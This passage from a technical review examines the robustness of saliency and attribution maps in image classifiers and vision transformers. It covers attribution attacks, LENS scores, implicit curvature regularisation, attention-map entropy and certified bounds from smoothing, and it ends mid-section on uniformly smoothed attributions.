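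*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* reports thickness for six datasets, and on each one the model with the highest top-k intersection also has the highest thickness or ties for it. This is not strong independent evidence, because thickness measures nearly the same thing as the top-k intersection it predicts. The paper attributes R2ET's weaker results to the method optimising a substitute for thickness, which does not always produce the thickest model.

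These tests do not show whether margins work better than Pearson correlation or cosine similarity. The longer paper leaves out AdvAAT, IGR and ART because they take too long to train. Its adversarial baseline searches for an image with a disturbed ranking, but then trains only on that image's classification loss, without a penalty on the attribution, so its low scores are not evidence against the objectives that have one. The MNIST figures also come from a Siamese network, which compares two images instead of classifying one, and use input gradients instead of IG, so R2ET's 85.7% is not comparable with the 56.13% for TRADES with IGR.

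## What do the robustness scores leave out?

Top-k intersection and Kendall's rank correlation measure stability, or how little an attribution map changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that the features it scores highly are the ones the model relies on. Many users expect it to match human judgement as well, for example by highlighting the object in the picture.

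An attribution map can be stable, faithful to the model or in line with what people expect without having the other two properties. Suppose an attribution method returns the same map for every image, with scores that fall steadily from the centre to the edges. No attack can change the map, so it gets a perfect score on every stability measure, but it contains no information about the model. A faithful map can also be unstable. The input gradient of f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) at the point (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 1) at (0.50, 0.51), and both gradients describe the model correctly. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, while most people would expect it to highlight the boat.

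Adversarial training changes the model, so a higher stability score may mean that the model now relies on steadier features or that the maps have become generic, like the edge maps that Joo and colleagues obtained when they gave their cosine term too much weight. Their insertion score, which restores pixels in order of importance, helps tell these cases apart. Wang and Kong's comparison of thirteen models measures only how stable the IG maps are.

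### When the top pixels move by one place

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that the usual scores can also mismeasure stability itself. Top-k intersection counts only exact matches. If the top pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one column to the right, the intersection drops from 1 to 0, although a viewer would hardly notice.

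Their alternative scores, called LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), accept near misses. Let S be the set of top k pixels for the original image and T the set for the perturbed image. N_w(S) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. The two scores are

LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k,

LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k.

Precision is the share of original top pixels that have a perturbed top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of perturbed top pixels that have an original one nearby. Both equal the top-k intersection at w = 0 and are 1 for the shifted line at w = 1. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over the surrounding window.

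They retrained Chen and colleagues' networks and attacked the IG maps with the top-k version of IFIA. In the table, w = 1 and k = 100 for the two MNIST datasets, and w = 2 and k = 1,000 for Flower.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | LENS recall | LENS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 46.35% | 62.09% | 94.27% |
| MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 53.78% | 61.27% | 96.90% |
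| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 64.06% | 78.17% | 97.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 38.41% | 91.18% | 93.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 74.40% | 95.71% | 96.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 69.53% | 96.08% | 96.97% |
| Flower | Natural | 17.89% | 40.91% | 51.28% |
| Flower | Ordinary adversarial | 59.41% | 84.44% | 91.65% |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 61.79% | 87.20% | 92.99% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the naturally trained model loses most of its top pixels by the strict count but almost none by either LENS score, so the attack mainly shifts them slightly. Kamath and colleagues conclude the same for MNIST because precision is high there. The recall doesn't support this, because 38% of the perturbed top pixels are not next to any original top pixel. The attack left some high scores near every important region but also created new ones elsewhere.

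The results also weaken the case for the norm penalty on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues measured a 26-point lead for IG-SUM-NORM over ordinary adversarial training in top-k intersection. Here, with the same network design, IG-SUM-NORM is 5 points behind. Its score barely changed between the studies, but the score for ordinary adversarial training rose from 46% to 74%.

High LENS scores need a comparison with chance. If an image has d pixels and the k top pixels of the second map lie at random positions, the expected precision is about

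1 − (1 − k/d)^((2w+1)²),

ignoring the edges of the image. For MNIST at w = 1, this is about 71%, compared with 13% for the top-k intersection. A wider window raises it further, and once the window covers the whole image, every pair of maps scores 100%.

On larger images, LENS separates noise from attacks well. For IG on a naturally trained SqueezeNet, tested with ImageNet photographs, random noise left 31% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, but LENS recall at w = 3 was 85%. The top-k attack left 5% in place, and recall was 28%. Noise therefore moved most high scores by a few pixels, while the attack moved them to another part of the image.

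These attacks targeted the usual top-k objective, not LENS. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote IFIA to target LENS precision directly, the new attack was weaker, even when measured by LENS precision. They conclude that attacking a locality-sensitive score may need different ideas, so the high LENS scores may partly reflect a lack of suitable attacks.

### Spreading out the top pixels

Kamath and colleagues also propose changing the attribution instead of the model. They suspect that maps are easier to attack when the top pixels are concentrated in one small region. Their procedure repeatedly picks the highest-scored remaining pixel and excludes the pixels in a window around it, until it has k pixels.

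For one Flower image under attack, top-k intersection was 0.14 with the ordinary top pixels and 0.22 with the spread-out pixels, while LENS recall for the spread-out pixels was 0.95 at w = 2. Much of the jump to 0.95 comes from how much of the image the windows cover. A Flower image has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, and 1,000 windows of 25 pixels contain 25,000 positions, counting overlaps. Pixels at random positions would score about 0.79, and the windows around spread-out pixels cover more of the image.

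Average LENS recall also hardly distinguishes a vulnerable model from a defended one. For spread-out pixels on Flower, it was 94.8% with natural training, 97.3% with ordinary adversarial training and 97.5% with IG-SUM-NORM. Without the tolerance for small shifts, spreading out the pixels reduced the overlap on MNIST, from 46% to 17% for the naturally trained model. The selection procedure also skips important pixels next to those already chosen and replaces them with less important ones, which may make the explanation less faithful.

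### What people see in the maps

To find out which score matches human perception, Kamath and colleagues showed people Flower images with two IG maps each. The participants did not know which map came from a perturbed image. They could answer that both maps explained the image well and were similar, that both explained it well but differed, that only one did, or that neither did.

An answer counted as agreement with top-k intersection only if it said that the original map alone explained the image. Every other answer except "neither" counted as agreement with LENS precision. By this count, 70% and 81% of the answers agreed with LENS precision in two comparisons with attacked images, and 94% did in a comparison with random noise. The paper does not give the number of participants, but the exact percentages fit 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers.

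The grouping makes the support for LENS look stronger than it is, because it includes people who noticed a change, both those who said the two maps explained the image but differed and those who preferred the perturbed map. In another comparison, more than half of the answers in the LENS group preferred the perturbed map. Such answers show that a map can remain plausible after an attack, but not that it stayed the same. A plausible replacement may be more dangerous than an implausible one, since the viewer has no reason to distrust it.

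### Stable maps that miss the object

In the 2022 workshop paper *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian asked ten people about maps from a model trained with the method of Chen and colleagues. All ten agreed that the maps did not line up with the object. The paper describes the maps of ordinary adversarially trained models as aligned with the object but easier to attack. The scores listed for the method of Chen and colleagues exactly match those of IG-SUM-NORM.

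Gali and colleagues blame the norm penalty, which they argue favours sparse maps with high scores on few pixels. For small perturbations, the penalty is close to ε‖∇L‖₁, the term used in input gradient regularisation. An ℓ1 penalty pushes a gradient entry of 0.01 towards zero as strongly as an entry of 1, so it tends to make small entries exactly zero. These entries can correspond to pixels in the object as well as the background.

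Ordinary adversarial training contains the same term, however. To first order, the two objectives are

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ for ordinary adversarial training,

L(x) + (1 + β) ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ for IG-SUM-NORM.

Chalasani and colleagues had already found that ordinary adversarial training makes IG maps sparser. IG-SUM-NORM applies the same pressure more strongly, by a factor of 1 + β. This makes the sparsity claim plausible, but it also means that attribution defences differ from ordinary adversarial training only in how much sparsity they produce.

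Gali and colleagues go further and suggest that the network can settle into a degenerate state in which its first and second derivatives are both close to zero. An input gradient could vanish this way, but completeness prevents an IG map from vanishing unless the input and the reference input produce the same output.

### Scoring stability and alignment together

As a remedy, Gali and colleagues add a third term to the training loss, alongside the classification loss and the penalty on IG changes. This term is the squared distance between the model's input gradient and that of an adversarially trained teacher network. They also propose "attribution-aware" scores. The one for top-k intersection multiplies two overlaps. The first is between the model's map and a reference map from an adversarially trained model, and the second is between the model's maps before and after the attack.

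The table gives the usual top-k intersection followed by the attribution-aware version.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 39.01% / 5.41% | 46.61% / 4.12% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 46.12% / 46.12% | 62.56% / 62.56% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72.08% / 51.48% | 72.45% / 58.42% |
| *Enhanced Regularizers* method | 81.50% / 59.21% | 81.00% / 66.45% |
| *Enhanced Regularizers* method with teacher | 82.31% / 62.34% | 82.89% / 73.28% |

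Under the new score, IG-SUM-NORM on MNIST drops from 10 points above ordinary adversarial training to 4 points below it. But the score favours adversarial training by design. The adversarially trained model is its own reference, so its overlap with the reference is always 100% and never lowers its score. Models with a teacher also have an advantage, because their training rewards them for resembling an adversarially trained network. The attribution-aware version of Kendall's correlation has another flaw, which is that it multiplies two correlations, so two negative values give a positive score. A map that correlates at −0.5 with the reference, and at −0.5 with itself after the attack, scores +0.25.

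The choice of reference rests on a theoretical link between robust predictions and alignment, defined as |xᵀg|/‖g‖₂ for an image x and gradient g. For a linear two-class model f(x) = wᵀx, alignment is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary, so a robust model must have high alignment. For neural networks, the relation holds only up to an error term. More importantly, alignment is measured against the whole image, including the background, so it cannot replace a person's judgement about which part matters.

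### Other attribution methods and larger images

A defence trained on one kind of attribution map does not always protect another. IG-SUM-NORM and AAT both scored lower in tests with input gradients than in tests with IG.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones. Their evidence comes from two ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, one trained naturally and one adversarially with ε = 8/255. They perturbed about 500 images with random noise and compared six attribution methods. Each cell in the table below gives the score for natural training, then for adversarial training.

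| Attribution method | Top-k intersection | LENS recall, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 38.25% → 17.25% | 78.75% → 72.45% |
| Image × gradient | 33.16% → 17.14% | 77.65% → 72.69% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10.27% → 23.74% | 24.87% → 41.47% |
| DeepLIFT | 29.07% → 55.72% | 76.41% → 97.46% |
| GradSHAP | 22.90% → 17.14% | 65.13% → 72.70% |
| IG | 26.38% → 19.47% | 71.48% → 73.35% |

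Adversarial training made four of the six methods less stable when measured by top-k intersection, but made four of them, including IG, more stable when measured by LENS recall. The conclusion therefore depends on the score. It also depends on the perturbation, because random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. When Ivankay and colleagues used IFIA on Restricted ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training raised the top-k intersection from 0.08 to 0.81. Their dataset has fewer classes but full-size photographs, so large images alone do not eliminate the benefit. Kamath and colleagues did not train IG-SUM-NORM on ImageNet, so their results do not show how attribution objectives behave at that scale.

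### A large learning rate instead of a penalty

The most detailed recent test across methods and architectures is *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026. It proposes implicit curvature regularisation (ICR), which is training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate just below the point where training diverges.

A large learning rate rules out sharply curved solutions. On a parabola with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηa|. The distance shrinks only if a is below 2/η, so a larger η permits less curvature with respect to the weights.

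Second, flatness in the weights limits the gradient with respect to the input. Take a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. The input gradient is Wᵀg and the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, so

‖∇ₓf‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖₂ × ‖∇_W f‖_F / ‖x‖₂.

Small weight gradients therefore limit the input gradient, provided the weights do not grow too much. The paper assumes that a similar ratio, summed over all layers, behaves well as the learning rate rises, and supports this assumption with a three-layer network on MNIST.

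This argument lowers a ceiling on curvature, which does not prove that the curvature itself falls. It also limits the size of gradients, while the robustness score in the experiments measures their direction. That score is

R = max ‖ e(x)/‖e(x)‖₂ − e(x̃)/‖e(x̃)‖₂ ‖₂ = 2 sin(α/2),

where e is the attribution and α the angle between the two maps. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The search also subtracts a very small penalty for changes in the model's log-probabilities.

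The main experiment trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Imagenette. The table gives the average R and its spread over 500 images. Lower values of R are better. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly.

| Training | Accuracy | R, input gradient | R, IG | R, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.24 |
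| Ordinary adversarial | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.19 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.22 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.08 |
| Softplus added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| ICR | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.05 ± 0.16 |

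For input gradients, an R of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36°, 0.21 to 12° and 0.10 to 6°. ICR was as stable as the gradient penalty and nearly as accurate. The network switched to softplus after training had the most stable maps, but its accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes, so those maps explain a model that no longer works.

ICR also takes little compute. It needs one forward and one backward pass per training step, like ordinary training. Adversarial training and SAM need two of each, and the gradient penalty took about four times as long as ICR.

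The spreads are larger than most of the averages. Since R is almost never negative, an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.24 means a minority of images remained far more sensitive than the rest. The difference between 0.21 and 0.10 is statistically significant with 500 images, but the spread describes variation between images, not between training runs.

The comparison with adversarial training is also weak because the ResNet-50 was trained on much smaller perturbations than the attack allowed. Training used ε = 0.0001, while the attack on the model's maps could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of 1. Even if ε applied to each of the 150,528 input values separately, the training perturbations would have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.04. A model trained on larger perturbations might have done much better. The attack was also mild, because it took ten steps and an ℓ2 distance of 1 spread evenly over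 the image changes each value by only 0.0026 standard deviations. The study did not test IG-NORM, AdvAAT or IGR, so it does not show whether a large learning rate can replace them.

ICR also did not lead for every attribution method and dataset. For IG on Imagenette, adversarial training did slightly better (0.04 against 0.05). On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced R for input gradients from 0.35 to 0.18, while ICR reduced it to 0.24. For IG on the same network, adversarial training reduced R from 0.11 to 0.07, but ICR raised it to 0.14. The gradient penalty had worked well on Imagenette, but on CIFAR-10 it raised R for input gradients to 0.57.

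On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ICR reduced R for input gradients on Imagenette from 0.11 to 0.07. A single large learning rate made this network unstable, so the final classification layer needed a rate ten times smaller than the other layers did. The method has not yet been scaled to ImageNet or to pretrained transformers.

### Why attention maps behave differently

Attention maps are another kind of explanation, which use a transformer's attention weights as importance scores. For each patch of an image, an attention layer computes weights that determine how much information the patch takes from every other patch. A softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to 1.

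*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* relates the stability of these maps to their entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where the aᵢ are the weights. The lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack may be able to move its weights. Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, so with two patches, a layer that can only produce the maximum entropy always has the weights (½, ½), and no attack can change them. If the layer can reach an entropy of zero, its weights can jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

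A large learning rate enlarges the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lets the layer reach a lower entropy. The same learning rate that steadies the gradients can therefore make attention maps less stable. To test this explanation, the experiments also included a ViT-B/16 trained without the softmax scaling. The table gives R on Imagenette for four kinds of attention map, along with the average entropy, which can be at most 5.27. Rollout and flow trace attention through successive layers.

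| Attention | Training | Last layer | Mean of layers | Rollout | Flow | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Unregularised | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Softmax | Ordinary adversarial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 5.27 |
| Softmax | ICR | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 5.03 |
| No softmax | Unregularised | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 4.66 |
| No softmax | Ordinary adversarial | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 4.69 |
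| No softmax | ICR | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 4.22 |

With softmax, ICR lowered the entropy and roughly tripled R for rollout, as the explanation predicts. The more stable softmax models had an entropy of 5.26 or 5.27, so on average their attention was almost uniform. Like the fixed map from the start of this section, their maps hardly change, but they also hardly distinguish one patch from another.

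Without softmax, ICR improved three of the four map types, but removing softmax had itself made two of them, the last-layer and rollout maps, less stable. Even with ICR, the last-layer maps were less stable without softmax (R = 0.33) than those of the unregularised softmax model (R = 0.14). For a fifth type, which combines attention with gradients, ICR made the maps less stable without softmax, raising R from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement appeared with only one of the activation functions tested, and changing the attention mechanism prevents the reuse of pretrained weights.

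The entropy account does not fit every result. On CIFAR-10, an unregularised softmax model had an average entropy close to the maximum, yet R for its last layer was 0.91, and ICR reduced it to 0.00. The theory concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach under attack, which an average over unperturbed images does not measure. In one Imagenette example, an attack concentrated nearly all of a softmax model's attention on a single patch. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the change, so a layer capable of sharp attention can still be stable.

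### From pixels to words

Chen and colleagues, Ivankay and colleagues, and Wang and Kong tested their norm, Pearson and cosine objectives on images, and their results do not apply directly to text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace, add or delete whole words. Text therefore has no obvious counterpart to a ball of radius ε around the input, and the inner maximisation becomes a search over discrete choices. If the number of words changes, the attributions before and after the attack have different lengths, so all three measures first need a rule for matching words.

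Tolerance for small shifts in attribution is also harder to justify in text than in images, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same part of an object, whereas in "not good" it matters which word has the high score. The entropy argument for attention is also limited, because it assumes a fixed number of tokens, the units into which a transformer divides its input. Without that assumption, there is no general limit on how strongly self-attention can amplify a change in its input.

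## Why do these defences come without certificates?

Adversarial training can make an attribution harder to attack, but it cannot prove that an attack will fail. For any image and any set of allowed perturbations, three quantities stand in a fixed order:

deviation found by an attack ≤ true worst-case deviation ≤ certified upper bound.

The inner maximisation in training and the attacks in testing give only a lower bound on the worst-case change in attribution, while a certificate gives an upper bound. For top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation, where a higher score is better, the bounds reverse, so the score measured under attack is an optimistic estimate of the worst case and a certificate would give a lower bound.

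The norm, Pearson and cosine objectives are all empirical defences, which means that their robustness is tested only against particular attacks. These tests can show that a model is vulnerable, but they can't rule out a more damaging perturbation that nobody tried. Suppose an attack turns one model's attribution map by 10° and a certificate rules out any turn above 40°. The worst case is then between 10° and 40°. If the same attack turns a second model's map by 15°, the second model may still be more robust, because a better attack might turn the first map by 35°.

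### How a search can miss the worst case

The search climbs towards a larger deviation and stops at a local peak, which need not be the highest one. This difficulty remains even if the attribution is a linear function of the perturbation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the attribution scores with respect to the input, so that a perturbation δ changes the attribution by Jδ. The squared ℓ2 change is δᵀPδ, with P = JᵀJ, and over an ℓ∞ ball it is largest at a corner. For an MNIST image, the ball has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) points out that this kind of problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

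Restarting from random points helps only if enough of them lead to the global maximum. If 1% do, 20 independent restarts will all miss it 82% of the time.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, refined IFIA for perturbations with a limited ℓ2 norm. Their attack starts at a random point, restarts several times and shortens its steps over time. If a step would change the predicted class, the attack halves it until the label holds, so it can approach the decision boundary without crossing it. Under this attack on MNIST, adversarial training for classification barely protected the input gradient. The adversarially trained model kept 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels in place and the naturally trained one 57.3%, while a random map would keep 25%. Levine and colleagues then trained a network with a squared ℓ2 penalty on changes in the gradient,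 which raised the overlap above 80%. They used the same attack in training and testing, and they note that this defence has no certificate.

An attacker who uses the softplus surrogate follows the gradients of a slightly different function from the one under attack, which can mislead the search. In a CIFAR-10 test of maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, Levine and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separately trained softplus network. The attacker's map also averaged only 512 copies, while the defended map averaged 8,192. Such a test measures how well perturbations transfer between systems, and an attack on the defended system itself might do more damage.

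An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, expect adaptive attacks to get past the existing attribution defences, by analogy with the many heuristic defences of predictions that such attacks had already defeated. AdvAAT's drop under a longer attack (on a different network) and the damage that a ranking attack did on the ADHD data are more direct evidence that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Neither result shows how the defended models would fare against an adaptive attack.

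Training also covers only the images in the training set, so even a perfect search around each of them would not show what happens around a new image. Testing on new images gives some statistical evidence. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 random test images, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at most about 0.3% of images from the same source. But an attacker can search for the images on which the attack succeeds, and the bound applies only to the attack tested.

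Finally, the training objective differs from the evaluation score. Wang and Kong's theorem links cosine similarity to Kendall's correlation only in expectation, so a certificate for the training objective would need a further argument to guarantee anything about the top k pixels.

### What a limit on curvature guarantees

A guarantee needs a fact that holds for every perturbation in the ball. For the input gradient, one such fact is a limit L on its rate of change: if the input moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the gradient changes by at most Lε. Let G be the length of the original gradient. The perturbed gradient then lies in a ball of radius Lε around the original one. If Lε is below G, the widest angle occurs where a line from the origin just touches this ball. The sine of that angle is Lε/G, so, as in the earlier bound for Pearson correlation,

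cosine similarity ≥ √(1 − (Lε/G)²).

With G = 1 and ε = 1, a limit of L = 0.5 guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.866, or an angle of at most 30°. With L = 2, the ball has a radius of 2 and contains both the zero vector and the exact opposite of the original gradient, so the bound guarantees nothing about the angle. The gradient may still be stable, but this argument does not prove it.

The same formula gives the largest perturbation for which a cosine similarity of c is certain:

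ε = (G/L) √(1 − c²).

For c = 0.99, G = 1 and L = 0.5, this is 0.28. Most of the attacks in the earlier experiments limit the change to each pixel rather than the ℓ2 distance. On MNIST, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 adds up to an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Any guarantee at that distance would require L to be below 0.12 times the length of the gradient.

L must also hold throughout the ball, but the curvature penalties and the ranking bound behind R2ET use the Hessian at a single point. The curvature a short distance away may be much larger.

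Dombrowski and colleagues' bound on the Hessian in terms of the weights holds everywhere, so it gives a valid L for a softplus network, but this L is usually far too large to be useful. For a fully connected network with four layers, β = 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10 for every weight matrix (the norm of a 100 × 100 matrix with entries typically around 0.1), the formula gives L ≈ 28 million, while the gradient's length is at most 10,000. Even at that length, guaranteeing a cosine similarity of 0.866 would require ε to be below 0.0002.

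A ReLU network generally has no finite L. In the earlier example of f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the gradient changes by 1.41 across the diagonal. Two points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together, so the change divided by the distance has no upper limit. Softplus makes L finite, but L grows with β, so the guarantee weakens as the softplus network gets closer to the ReLU network it approximates.

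Integrated gradients (IG) do not always avoid the jump. A ReLU network without bias terms has the same gradient everywhere on the straight line from a black image to the input. IG is then the input multiplied by the gradient, pixel by pixel, and it jumps wherever the gradient does.

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the gradient is constant. Levine and colleagues describe a method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that computes the radius of an ℓ2 ball lying inside the current piece. No perturbation inside that ball changes the gradient. For a single unit with input wᵀx + b, the distance to the border is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖₂. In a large network, the nearest of many thousands of borders sets the radius, so one unit close to switching makes it tiny.

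### An upper bound that assumes linearity

Wang and Kong's 2023 paper avoids the search for a global L by assuming that the attribution is linear in the input throughout the ball. The largest change in the attribution then follows from J at the original image alone. For perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, it is

ξε,

where ξ is the largest singular value of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. For an ℓ∞ ball, a simple conversion multiplies this by √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong derive an alternative that they find much tighter:

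ε √(Σ |Pᵢⱼ|), with the sum over all entries of P.

Dividing either bound by the length of the original attribution gives the sine of the largest angle, as in the curvature calculation.

Requiring an unchanged label does not lower the ℓ2 bound. In a linear model of the attribution, the worst perturbation and its opposite do equal damage. Wang and Kong consider only the strongest rival class. If one of the two perturbations makes that class win, the other moves away from it and so satisfies the label requirement. With several rivals, the requirement could exclude both perturbations. The true worst-case damage would then be smaller, and the bound would still hold but be looser.

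The method's weak point is that it assumes linearity without verifying it. In the ℓ2 experiments, up to 6.2% of the attacked IG maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lay outside the bound, compared with at most 0.42% on CIFAR-10. These tests used a 20-step PGD attack, which normally targets the prediction. A search for the largest change in attribution might have found more violations.

As a remedy, Wang and Kong multiply the bound by a correction factor. They move the image by ε in the direction that J stretches most, measure the actual change in the attribution, and enlarge the bound if the change exceeds ξε. No attacked map exceeded the corrected bound. But the correction can still be too small, because the factor measures the error in only one direction and the derivation replaces the size of the error with a lower estimate.

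For example, let f(x) = x₁ + x₁²/2 + 250x₂⁴, with the original input at (0, 0) and ε = 0.1. The input gradient is (1 + x₁, 1000x₂³). At the origin, J stretches only the x₁ direction, by a factor of 1, so the bound on the change is 0.1. A step of 0.1 along x₁ changes the gradient by 0.1, and the correction factor stays at 1. A step of 0.1 along x₂ changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is ten times the bound. This turns the gradient by 45°, compared with at most 6° under the bound.

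In the ℓ∞ experiments, every map attacked with the 200-step IFIA stayed within the looser bound. Each cell below gives the average angle between the original and attacked IG maps, and then the average upper bound.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.05 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 15.4° / 38.7° | 19.0° / 55.2° | 26.6° / 45.3° |
| IG-NORM | 16.5° / 31.9° | 12.6° / 46.4° | 21.6° / 35.3° |
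| AdvAAT | 11.3° / 26.3° | 9.4° / 44.9° | 28.7° / 39.4° |
| ART | 12.8° / 64.3° | 9.7° / 53.7° | 31.0° / 35.6° |
| TRADES | 16.0° / 33.5° | 13.7° / 51.6° | 23.0° / 36.4° |
| TRADES + IGR | 17.6° / 26.6° | 15.1° / 44.5° | 23.2° / 35.0° |

If the bounds are valid, the average worst case for each model lies between its measured angle and its upper bound. On every dataset, all six ranges overlap, so these figures do not show that any model is more robust than another. On MNIST, TRADES with IGR, the cosine regulariser, has nearly the lowest upper bound but the largest measured angle.

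Wang and Kong also find that models with a higher Kendall's correlation under attack tend to have a smaller bound on the angle. These correlations match those in their 2022 paper to four decimal places. The attacks in that paper allowed ε = 0.3 on the two MNIST datasets and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while the bounds are for 0.05 and 0.1. The comparison therefore seems to use different perturbation sizes for the bounds and the attacks.

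The calculation requires a softplus network and second derivatives. J has one entry for every pair of input values, or 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion for a standard ImageNet image. The 2023 paper describes the bounds as scalable and evaluates them on ImageNet, but Wang and Kong's 2024 paper calls this approach intractable for larger images on modern networks.

The result is an approximate bound, not a formal certificate. It would become a certificate for any given image if someone proved that the attribution is linear in the ball, or proved a limit on how far it departs from linearity.

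### Certificates for averaged maps

Averaging a map over random noise removes the jumps. If we average the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input, we get about (0.514, 0.486) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.486, 0.514) at (0.50, 0.51). These averaged gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.998, whereas the unsmoothed ones are at right angles. The ranking of the two inputs still reverses, because their scores are almost equal.

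Levine and colleagues turn this effect into a certificate for top-k intersection. Let h be any attribution with scores between 0 and 1, and let h̄ be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most ρ, then Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) changes by at most ρ/σ for every feature i. Feature i therefore stays at least level with feature j throughout the ball if

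Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x).

The factor of 2 appears because one score may fall while the other rises. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with an averaged score of 0.60 cannot rank below any pixel with a score of 0.48 or less.

Applying this test to the i-th and (2k − i)-th highest scores is enough to certify that at least i of the top k pixels stay in the top k. With k = 1,000, a sufficient gap between the 600th and 1,400th scores guarantees that at least 600 pixels stay. If fewer stayed, more than 400 newcomers would have entered the top 1,000. At least one of them would have come from below rank 1,400 and overtaken a pixel from the top 600.

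The theorem makes no assumption about the network, so it covers ReLU networks without a softplus surrogate. It also protects a user who does not know whether someone has altered the image, because a certificate for the observed image covers every image within distance ρ, including the unaltered original.

In practice, a program can only estimate the average from a finite number q of noisy copies. The estimate for each of the n scores is then uncertain by

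c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) ),

where p is the probability with which the certificate holds. For a standard ImageNet image and p = 0.95, 50 copies give c = 0.395. Two scores would have to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the test could say anything, even for a vanishingly small perturbation. Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces c to 0.031 but requires 8,192 gradient calculations for one map. The certificate compares the estimated map of the observed image with the exact average for the perturbed one. A comparison between two estimated maps would need a further allowance for error.

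Even with that many copies, the guarantees for ordinary averaged gradients were too weak to be useful. Levine and colleagues therefore set the top fraction τ of the scores in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0, then averaged the results. A pixel's score is the share of noisy copies in which it is in that top fraction. This "Sparsified SmoothGrad" gives useful guarantees on ImageNet, although they become loose for larger perturbations.

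The ImageNet results hold only for very small perturbations. Levine and colleagues use ρ = 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With the usual 256 brightness levels, an attacker could change 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. The first IFIA tests allowed a change of eight levels in every value, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 12, or 400 times ρ.

The guarantee also applies only to the averaged and thresholded map. Someone who looks at the plain gradient or the IG map of the same network has no protection, because the method changes neither the training nor the network.

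### A published cosine bound with a gap in its proof

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, apply the same idea to cosine similarity. They average an attribution g over points drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r around the image:

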